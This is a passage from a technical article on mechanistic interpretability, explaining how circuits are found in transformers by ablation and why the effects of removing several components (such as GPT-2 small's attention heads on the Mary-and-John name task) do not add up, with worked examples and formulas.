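# Finding circuits by single-component ablation or by learned masks, and why the effects of removal do not add up

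## Circuits, ablation and the problem of choosing components

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. Much of their work concerns circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. A component is any part that researchers can remove as a unit: an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or the connection (an "edge") between two of these. To find out whether a component matters, they ablate it by replacing its output with one that lacks its usual information, and then measure how much worse the model does.

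Removing several components together can reduce the model's performance by more or less than the sum of the reductions from removing each one alone. A list of individually important components may therefore not be a circuit, and two careful methods can return different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model.

### The residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of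 all earlier layers. No layer overwrites the stream, so a later layer can delete an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI and the usual test subject in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, which makes 144 heads. If x is the stream that enters an attention layer, the layer's update is

x → x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

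where each h is one head. A head moves information from one token position to another. The layer's MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, then adds its own output in the same way. Textbooks usually describe an attention layer differently, with the heads' results stacked and multiplied by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The sum is the more useful one here, because an experimenter can replace one head's term and leave the other eleven alone. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

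The components' outputs are summed, but their effects on the answer don't necessarily add up, because later components take earlier outputs as input. Replacing one term in the sum therefore also changes later terms.

### One prompt and one number

The natural next word after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" is "Mary", and the obvious wrong one is "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated many such sentences from 15 templates and traced GPT-2 small's handling of them to a circuit of 26 attention heads. They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model favoured the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

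Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to accuracy or the probability of "Mary" for two main reasons. Components that raise both names equally, such as those that only signal that some name should come next, do not affect it. It is also roughly linear in the residual stream, so a component that writes one unit in favour of "Mary" adds about one unit to the difference whatever the others do. Probability is not linear in this way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also grow because the wrong name's logit fell, so crude damage to a model that strongly favours the wrong name will look like an improvement.

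### What to put in a component's place

Ablation needs a replacement value, and three are common.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that a head would lose information about which name to produce but keep the information that a name should come next.

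Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in the fact under test. For the Mary and John sentence, the counterfactual might be "Alice and Bob went to the store; Charlie gave a drink to". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use resample ablation in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because it sets a component only to values that the component actually produces for some input.

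The choice of ablation affects which circuit is found. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. The program uses one of the edges only for token positions. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resample ablation preserves that information and the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes it and the edge looks essential. Three discovery algorithms that used resample ablation had failed to recover the "true" circuit as defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit by resample ablation, all three recovered it perfectly. A claim that a component belongs to a circuit is therefore incomplete unless the type of ablation is specified.

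The choice of counterfactual prompt also affects which components the experiment finds. If only the second "John" becomes "Mary", the experiment picks out components that track which person is the indirect object. Changing every name, as in the Alice and Bob version, also exposes components that detect repeated names, since no name repeats in the new sentence.

### Noising and denoising

Copying activations between two prompts, a technique known as activation patching, can go in either direction.

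In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the original prompt, replacing one component's activation with the stored one. The model recomputes everything downstream. If the logit difference falls, the intact run depended on that component. Resample ablation of a single component is the same procedure, and the size of the fall is that component's single-component drop.

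In denoising, the experimenter stores activations from the original prompt and inserts one component's activation into a run on the counterfactual prompt. If the preference for "Mary" over "John" returns, that activation was enough to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising the same component can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's stored value already reflects everything upstream. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because the word "Peace" is still missing. When either of two components can do the job alone, however,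 noising one of them has no effect, and denoising either one restores the answer.

Noising and denoising give very different results on some tasks. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked every attention head by each method and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement, where the paired prompts differ by a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996. For the name task with unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. In causal inference terms, which they use, noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE) and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). They attribute the difference to interaction between a component and the rest of the model.

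### Faithfulness and necessity

Testing a circuit means ablating many components at once. Let N be the set of all n components under study, and let Y(S) be the average logit difference when the experimenter ablates the components in S and the rest run normally. Then Y(∅) is the performance of the intact model and Y(N) the performance with everything ablated. For a circuit C, with N∖C standing for all components outside it:

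Faithfulness(C) = [Y(N∖C) − Y(N)] / [Y(∅) − Y(N)]

Necessity(C) = [Y(∅) − Y(C)] / [Y(∅) − Y(N)]

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit runs normally. Mueller and colleagues score it 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the intact model. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit is ablated. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Slaying the Hydra* and call it "kill".

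Both formulas contain the joint drop D(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S), the fall in performance from ablating the whole set S. Necessity is D(C)/D(N), and faithfulness is 1 − D(N∖C)/D(N). If drops were additive, D(C) and D(N∖C) would sum to D(N), and the two scores would be equal for every circuit.

Faithfulness and necessity differ for the best-studied circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads by resampling them at every token position on 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, ablating the circuit lowered it by 4.75, and ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. These figures give a faithfulness of about 0.61 and a necessity of about 1.29. Necessity exceeds 1 because the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone,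 so ablating them as well restores part of the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues had reported that the same circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They used mean ablation position by position and divided the circuit's score by the intact model's, without subtracting a fully ablated baseline. Miller and colleagues varied such settings and found that the percentage rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and fell when they ablated at every token position. When they ablated edges at specific positions, which they consider the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. A faithfulness score therefore means little on its own, and comparing methods is informative only when the ablation and the prompts are the same.

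Completeness is a stricter requirement. The circuit must contain every component that can contribute to the behaviour, including backups that matter only after another component has failed.

### The search over subsets

The selection problem is to find, given n components and a threshold t, say 0.9, the smallest subset C of N for which Faithfulness(C) is at least t. Each component is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ candidate subsets. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies the number of subsets as the primary challenge for circuit discovery, since any subnetwork might be the circuit.

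GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³, possible subsets of heads, without counting MLP blocks or edges. Testing a billion subsets a second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. Even if the circuit were known in advance to have 26 heads, about 3 × 10²⁸ possibilities would remain. Ablating each head once, by contrast, takes 144 runs per prompt.

Practical methods therefore accept circuits that may not be the smallest. One procedure in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts with the whole network, goes through the components in order, and deletes any whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. It repeats this until a full pass deletes nothing. Removing any single component from the resulting circuit would then make it unfaithful. A much smaller faithful circuit may still exist, because the procedure never tests most subsets of the components.

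The threshold is a further arbitrary choice. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Mueller and colleagues avoid fixing a threshold by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them, and plotting a curve. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), for which higher is better. The area between the curve and the line at 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that a circuit's CPR improves when it includes components that help with the task, whereas its CMD improves when its preference for the correct answer is closer in strength to the full model's.

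Researchers are also sometimes unclear about what the search is for. They may want to know how important one component is, which set of components suffices for the behaviour, or which set must be removed before the behaviour stops. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that nearly every study scores components one at a time and then uses the scores to select or ablate sets. Two idealised cases with components A and B show why answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

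| Arrangement | Drop from ablating A alone | Smallest set that suffices | Smallest set whose removal stops the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each supply the answer, and either is enough | None | A, or B | A and B |
| B turns A's output into the answer | All of it | A and B | A, or B |

In the redundant case, removing A alone has no effect on the behaviour, even though A on its own is a perfectly faithful circuit. Switching the behaviour off requires removing B as well. In the serial case, removing A alone eliminates the behaviour, but A cannot produce it alone. Real models mix the two arrangements, and the effects of removal are partial rather than all or nothing.

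One family of methods ablates each component individually and measures the effect, then uses those measurements to rank the components or to add and remove them one at a time. The other family gives every component an inclusion weight, trains all the weights together by gradient descent on the performance of the whole selection, and then rounds each weight to either keep or remove its component.

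## What it means for drops not to add up

Ablating a set of components S lowers the logit difference by the joint drop D(S). Ablating nothing costs nothing, so D(∅) = 0. D(A) is short for the drop from ablating component A alone, and D(AB) for the drop from ablating A and B together. If the effects of removal added up, D(AB) would equal D(A) + D(B). The interaction between A and B is the discrepancy:

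I(A,B) = D(AB) − D(A) − D(B)

When I(A,B) is positive, the joint drop is superadditive: losing both components costs more than the two separate losses suggest. When it is negative, the joint drop is subadditive. Moving the terms around gives a second way to read the same quantity:

I(A,B) = [D(AB) − D(B)] − D(A)

The bracket is the drop from ablating A in a model where B is already ablated. The interaction is therefore the change in A's importance once B is gone. The formula is symmetric in A and B, so B's importance changes by the same amount once A is gone.

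In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should prefer endings above 32, and the score is the average logit of those endings minus the average logit of the rest. Numbering the blocks from 0, ablating block 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating block 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate drops, 0.891. The difference is an interaction of about +0.22, and it arises because each block partly compensates for the loss of the other. Blocks 0 and 2 had an interaction of −0.391, which is consistent with a chain in which block 2 uses block 0's output and contributes less once block 0 is ablated.

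Whether drops add up also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose A and B each contribute 2 to a logit difference of 4 and do nothing else. They don't interact on the logit scale. But the probability of the right name, out of the two names, is about 98% with both components, 88% with one and 50% with neither. Ablating one lowers this probability by 10 percentage points and ablating both lowers it by 48, so they have an interaction of +28 points on the probability scale.

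### Interactions of every order

With three components, the single drops and the pair interactions may still fail to account for the joint drop. What remains is the three-way interaction:

I(A,B,C) = D(ABC) − D(AB) − D(AC) − D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

The same alternating pattern gives the interaction of a set T of any size, where |T| is the number of components in T and the sum runs over all subsets R of T:

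I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) D(R)

For a single component this is just its own drop. Adding the interactions of all non-empty subsets T of S gives back the joint drop:

D(S) = Σ I(T) = single drops + pair interactions + three-way interactions + …

The interactions sum to D(S) because the drops of all smaller sets cancel. For any proper subset R of S, D(R) appears in the interaction of every set T that contains R and lies within S, with a plus sign in half of these interactions and a minus sign in the other half. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this decomposition for noising, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply it to the model's whole vector of logits instead of a single score.

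The decomposition holds for any function of sets, so we learn nothing about transformers from it until someone measures the terms. For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, there are 144 single drops, 10,296 pair interactions and 487,344 three-way interactions, and 2¹⁴⁴ − 1 terms in total. The formula is useful in practice only if most of these terms are close to zero. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that researchers who leave interactions unmeasured are implicitly assuming that they are zero. Their formal treatment, *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), splits a function in a similar way but measures each term against draws from a distribution of inputs, whereas the formulas above compare the intact model with one fixed kind of ablation.

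Stopping at pairs can miss the whole effect. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English one hardly changes the output, because the other words are enough. If any one of three components can supply 4 points of the score, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every single-component drop and every pair interaction is zero. The three-way interaction is +4. If all three components must be present for the same 4 points, each single-component drop is 4, each pair interaction is −4, and the three-way interaction is again +4. A positive three-way interaction can therefore come from either redundancy or dependence.

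One identity makes the higher orders easier to handle. Gong and colleagues show that the cost of ablating a component u after a set S is already gone equals u's single drop plus every interaction, of any order, that links u to members of S:

D(S ∪ {u}) − D(S) = D(u) + Σ I(R ∪ {u}), over all non-empty subsets R of S

Measuring D(S ∪ {u}), D(S) and D(u) therefore gives only the sum of these interactions, in which large terms of opposite sign can cancel.

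### A model with six components

A made-up model with six components, A to F, contains the main cases in a form small enough to check by hand. Its score is the sum of four parts:

- 4 if A or B is present
- 4 if C and D are both present
- −1 if E is present
- 1 if F is present

The intact model scores 4 + 4 − 1 + 1 = 8, and the model with everything ablated scores 0. A and B are redundant, C and D work only together, E lowers the score, and F works independently. Ablating each component alone gives drops of 0 for A, 0 for B, 4 for C, 4 for D, −1 for E and 1 for F. E's drop is negative because the model scores higher without it.

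Only two interactions differ from zero:

I(A,B) = 4 − 0 − 0 = +4

I(C,D) = 4 − 4 − 4 = −4

Ablating A doesn't lower the score while B remains, but ablating both lowers it by 4 points. C and D together add 4 points, and ablating C alone removes all 4, so ablating D afterwards lowers the score no further. The table compares the sum of the single drops with the drop from ablating the whole set at once, for several sets of components.

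| Components ablated | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 4 |
| C and D | 8 | 4 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 |
| E and F | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and F | 1 | 5 |
| A, B, C and D | 8 | 8 |
| All six | 8 | 8 |

The single drops add up to 8, exactly the drop from ablating the whole model, even though the model is far from additive. The +4 from A and B cancels the −4 from C and D. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a test for interactions that takes little compute, which is to ablate a group of heads together and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects. A mismatch proves that the heads interact, but they warn that a match may only mean that the interactions cancel.

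The six components have 64 subsets, counting the empty one. The sum of single drops is right for 40 of them and wrong by 4 for the other 24, which contain both A and B or both C and D, but not all four. A researcher who checked only the full set would miss the error, but would probably find it by trying a few subsets at random.

A and B also look the same as a seventh component that does nothing, since all three would have a single drop of zero. Gong and colleagues prove a more general version of this by constructing a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, output derivative and single drop in the intact model. No score that uses only those measurements can tell the two apart.

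The pair formula also applies to two whole sets. Let K be a circuit, R the set of all other components and N the two together. Then I(K,R) = D(N) − D(K) − D(R), and the definitions of faithfulness and necessity give:

Faithfulness(K) − Necessity(K) = I(K,R) / D(N)

In the example, the circuit made of A, C and D has a faithfulness of 1, because it scores 8 on its own. Its necessity is 0.5, because B still contributes 4 points when the circuit is removed. The gap of 0.5 equals the interaction (+4) divided by the total drop (8).

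GPT-2 small's 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task has a gap in the other direction, with necessity about 0.68 higher than faithfulness. The gap comes from an interaction between the circuit and the remaining heads, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured at −2.52. Once the circuit has been ablated, ablating the remaining heads as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone did.

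### How well sums predict real ablations

One way to check whether the interactions in trained models are large enough to matter is to fit an additive model to some ablations and test it on others. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, did this for 13 heads from the Mary and John circuit, divided into three groups, by ablating 239 different subsets of them. An additive model with a separate effect for each group, depending on how many of its heads were missing, reached an R² of 0.752 on held-out subsets, leaving about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Giving each head its own effect barely improved the fit (0.759). Adding three terms for the interactions between pairs of groups raised R² to 0.907.

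Pairwise interactions did not fully account for the effects of ablating whole groups. Erramilli found a remaining three-way interaction of 0.319 logits under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation. The choice of subsets probably made interactions look more important than a uniform sample would, because Erramilli deliberately included many subsets that removed at least two of the three main heads, which is when backups compensate most. The held-out test also used a single sentence template.

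On a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the same procedure found no clear benefit from including interactions. The components were eight directions in the residual stream, one in each of eight layers, that separate harmful prompts from benign ones. The score was the model's preference for openings that refuse over openings that comply. An additive model with a correction for the size of the intervention reached an R² of 0.983. Adding the products of all 28 pairs of directions raised this to 0.984, with no detectable fall in the average error. Together, the two experiments show that researchers can test whether a given set of components is additive, and that some sets are. Because the experiments differ in the model, the task and the kind of component, they don't show that larger models are more additive.

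### What noising measures

Interaction also explains why the two directions of activation patching disagree. Take one component and treat everything that reaches the later layers without passing through it as "the rest". Each of the two can carry activations from the original prompt or from the counterfactual prompt, which makes four possible runs:

| | Component carries original | Component carries counterfactual |
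|---|---|---|
| Rest carries original | y₁₁ (the intact run) | y₁₀ (noising) |
| Rest carries counterfactual | y₀₁ (denoising) | y₀₀ (the counterfactual run) |

Noising measures y₁₁ − y₁₀, the natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising measures y₀₁ − y₀₀, the pure indirect effect (PIE). Both change the same component in the same way, but against different backgrounds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two effects INT, for interaction:

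NIE = PIE + INT, where INT = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

Denoising gives a "pure" effect because it changes only the component's own output and leaves everything that bypasses the component at its counterfactual value. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every component. A single-component drop from resample ablation is a natural indirect effect (NIE), so it includes this interaction term.

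In the six-component model, suppose the counterfactual run is missing all six components. Noising then removes one component from the full model, and denoising adds one component to the empty model.

| Component | Noising (NIE) | Denoising (PIE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and likewise B | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| C, and likewise D | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising finds C and D but misses A and B, and denoising does the reverse. Their rankings of the six components have a correlation of −0.09, so one is useless for predicting the other. Heimersheim and Nanda compare serial dependence to an AND gate and redundancy to an OR gate.

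INT compares the effects of a component being present, whereas I(A,B) compares the effects of removal. They have opposite signs here, so redundancy gives A an INT of −4 and the pair an I(A,B) of +4.

INT can also be zero for a component whose drop doesn't add to its neighbour's, because denoising inserts a component's stored output, while a component left unablated recomputes its output from whatever it receives. Suppose D did nothing except turn C's output into an answer worth 4 points. Noising either component would lower the score by 4, and denoising either would restore 4, since D can rebuild the answer from C's restored output and D's stored output is already the answer. INT would therefore be zero for both. Ablating both would also lower the score by 4, not 8, so I(C,D) would be −4.

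The sign of INT also does not identify the kind of relationship. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive values for heads that are useful only when other heads are active. They also found them for heads that push the model towards the wrong name, which do less harm in the intact model than in isolation.

### Curvature and the size of the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of INT. Let z be the residual stream at the point where the component adds its output, and let Ψ(z) be the final score as a function of z, so that Ψ includes all downstream computation. Moving from the counterfactual prompt to the original changes the component's output by a vector δ_M and the rest of the stream at that point by a vector δ_B. In the four runs, z lies at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B.

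INT is the change in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram minus the change along the opposite side. If Ψ is smooth, each change is an integral of a first derivative, and the difference between the two is an integral of a second derivative. The result is:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram, and the last factor is the maximum curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore at most the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in the rest, times the maximum curvature of the downstream computation.

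For example, suppose the stream has only two coordinates, u and v, and both are 0 on the counterfactual prompt. On the original prompt, the component sets u to 2 and the rest of the model sets v to 3. If Ψ = 5u + 7v, noising lowers the score by 10 and denoising raises it by 10, so INT is zero. The same is true of any affine Ψ (linear apart from a possible constant), however large the changes. If Ψ = uv, the intact score is 6, noising lowers it to 0, and denoising leaves it at 0. INT is then 6, which equals the bound of 2 × 3 × 1.

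Curvature alone does not produce an interaction. With Ψ = u² + v², noising and denoising both give an effect of 4, because no term contains both u and v. The bound allows an interaction of up to 12 here, but the actual value is zero. The interaction is also zero when the component, or the rest of the stream, has the same value on both prompts.

The bound fits an experiment on six heads in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved each head's patched activation gradually from its original to its counterfactual value, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

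Putting a number on the curvature is much harder than proving that it matters, because Ψ covers all later layers. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) takes a first step. It studies a different kind of removal, which edits a component's weights so that it can no longer write in a certain direction. For edits in two layers, the part of the effect missed by treating each layer separately is again a double integral of a mixed second derivative. Khemais then derives an explicit bound on how sharply one attention head responds to a change in a single token it reads from. The bound held at all 12 places where Khemais checked it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but it covers only one attention layer at a time, and Khemais expects that chaining it through many layers would make it loose. So far, the curvature result is more useful for explaining when interaction should be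 small than for predicting how large it will be.

### Rankings from the two directions

If components interact only weakly, noising and denoising should rank them in nearly the same order. The correlations that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found across attention heads vary with both the counterfactual prompt and the model.

| Task | Model | Counterfactual prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
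| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | The year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | Unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 medium | Unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | The year's last two digits become 01 | 0.10 |

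The two Mary and John rows for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison, because only the counterfactual changes while the model and task stay the same. Swapping the names keeps most activations close to their original values, and the rankings nearly agree. Using unrelated names moves the activations further, and the agreement falls sharply. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern across tasks to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The number of changed words would be a poor substitute for that similarity, since the year task changes only two digits and its correlation is about as low as the one for unrelated names. The bound concerns distances between activations, and a small edit to the text can produce a large distance.

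These correlations cover all heads, including the many that hardly affect the task. Reordering those heads can lower the correlation as much as reordering the important ones, so the two methods could still agree on many of the important heads when the correlation is only 0.15. The theory also doesn't explain why the larger GPT-2 models show less agreement. Their activations might move further or their later layers might be more curved, but the rankings alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

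Choosing very similar prompts to avoid the problem also hides components, such as four heads in the Mary and John circuit that help to detect a repeated name. When the counterfactual swaps the names, noising ranks none of the four in the top 26 of the 144 heads, but when it uses unrelated names, one of them ranks second. The prompts that expose these heads also produce large interactions.

### Why compiled models are an easy test

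Researchers who want to check a circuit-discovery method need a model whose true circuit they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces such models. The compiler translates a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers, into transformer weights without training. Researchers know the circuit because they know the program it was compiled from. One of the paper's examples is the letter-x task on which Miller and colleagues compared types of ablation.

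Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in 129 compiled Tracr programs from the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, its absolute value was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

This follows from how the models are built. Tracr stores each program variable along separate directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all the others, and an operation takes input only from the variables that the program passes to it. The compiled models also have no layer normalisation, the rescaling step that makes every component's contribution depend on the size of the whole stream in ordinary transformers. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its variable. Interaction can arise only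 if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the prompts, such as when it compares two counts.

Benchmarks of this kind are therefore easy for methods that score components one at a time. Noising and denoising agree on most compiled programs, and no component acts as a backup for another, so single-component scores are unlikely to fail in the ways that matter in GPT-2. A method that fails on compiled models has a real defect, but a perfect result there is weak evidence that the method can handle redundancy in a trained model. Lindner and colleagues themselves describe the compiled models as not necessarily realistic. The finding is about INT, and drops can still fail to add up in these models. When two components in a chain each account for the whole output, ablating both causes no larger a drop than ablating one. This subadditivity doesn't distort single-component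 scores, because ablating either component alone still causes a large drop.

The count of 99 covers only the compiled programs. InterpBench also includes 86 models that its developers trained to be more realistic. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the training makes interventions on the new model have the same effects as interventions on the compiled one. The trained model could therefore keep some of the compiled program's additivity, but the only way to find out is to measure INT on the trained model separately.

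Even in a compiled model, whether components interact depends on which parts the experimenter treats as components. Erramilli compiled two programs that detect the letter A followed by the letter B. The compiler creates a variable that records whether the pattern is present. When that variable is among the components, an additive model predicts the output perfectly. Erramilli then used only the components that exist before the pattern is detected, which record the current letter and the previous one. An additive model of these explained only about half of the variation in the detector, and adding products of pairs of components to the model explained all of it.

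To check that the model uses this information, Erramilli replaced the detector in the final residual stream with a reconstruction. The additive reconstruction restored the output to an R² of about 0.55, and the one with products restored it to 1.00. The program was the same throughout, so an interaction depends on how the network is divided into components. Two researchers studying the same computation can correctly measure different interactions if one ablates heads and the other ablates neurons.

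## Why removing parts of a transformer has non-additive effects

Components of a transformer interact because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, and because several of the steps between a component and the answer are nonlinear. Even in a network where every step is linear, the first cause is enough to make the performance drop from removing several components together differ from the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

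### One component reads from another

Suppose component A adds a points to the score directly. A later component B adds b + ga, where b comes from the rest of the model and g is a fixed gain on what B reads from A. Under zero ablation the drops are:

D(A) = a + ga

D(B) = b + ga

D(AB) = a + b + ga

I(A,B) = −ga

The contribution from A through B, ga, is counted in both single drops but only once in the joint drop. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the single drops are 3 and 2, the joint drop is 4 and the interaction is −1. If g is −0.5 instead, B partly cancels A, so the single drops are 1 and 0, the joint drop is 2 and the interaction is +1.

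In the second case, B follows the same formula whether or not A is present, and only its input changes. B looks like a dormant backup because ablating it loses nothing in the intact model but loses 1 point once A is gone.

GPT-2 small has many pairs of heads in which one depends on the other. On the Mary and John task, a group of heads uses position information from earlier heads to steer later heads' attention away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for all 36 pairs of a steering head and an earlier head. All the interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, so removing either head had less effect once the other was gone.

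In a linear network, two components that don't read from each other never interact. If A and a neighbour both feed B, B passes on a fixed fraction of each one's output, so the drops from removing each separately add up exactly to the drop from removing both. Such neighbours can interact only if a nonlinear step comes later.

### Attention and MLP blocks

An attention head gives every earlier position a score, s, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

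weight on position i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so no weight can exceed 1, however high its attention score rises. Suppose a late head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John" and adds 4 points times its weight on "Mary" to the model's score. Components A and B each raise the attention score of "Mary" by 3. How far the model's score falls when they are removed depends on the gap between the attention scores of "Mary" and "John" when neither component is present.

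| Gap without A and B | Head adds, intact | Head adds, one ablated | Head adds, both ablated | Single drop | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 | 3.81 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 1.99 | +1.63 |
| −3 | 3.81 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 3.62 | 0 |
| −6 | 2.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 1.99 | −1.63 |

Each component, A or B, does the same thing in all three rows. In the top row, either one alone almost saturates the attention, so they are redundant. In the bottom row, neither achieves much without the other. So if the rest of the model changes the gap from one prompt to another, the same two components could be redundant on the first prompt and depend on each other on the second.

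Attention heads also multiply two quantities, the attention weights and the information at each position, so a component that affects one interacts with a component that affects the other. The gated MLP blocks in Llama, Qwen and similar models multiply too. Each neuron computes two linear functions of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. If A supplies one factor and B the other, they behave like C and D in the six-component model, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero.

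### Normalisation

The rescaling step before the logits divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length, so every component affects how much the others contribute to the logits. Ablating an important component usually shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller S amplifies the remaining contributions.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of this effect for a head with no other components after it. Let S′ be the factor after ablation. The head's direct effect, DE, is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token when no later component responds, measured with the original S. Then:

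Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution.

For example, let heads A and B each write 3 units towards the correct answer while the rest of the model writes 8 units in an unrelated direction. The stream's length is √(6² + 8²) = 10. If the model always rescales the stream to length 10, the intact logit is 6. Ablating A leaves a stream of length 8.54, so S/S′ is 1.17 and the logit changes by 0.17 × 6 − 1.17 × 3 = −2.49, a smaller drop than the 3 that A contributed. Ablating both heads lowers the logit by the full 6, which is 1.02 more than the two single drops together. A and B therefore look like partial backups for each other, although neither changes its output.

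Measuring the logit difference doesn't remove the effect, because the factor scales both logits. Rushing and Nanda studied a head in the small model Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

### The scale of the score

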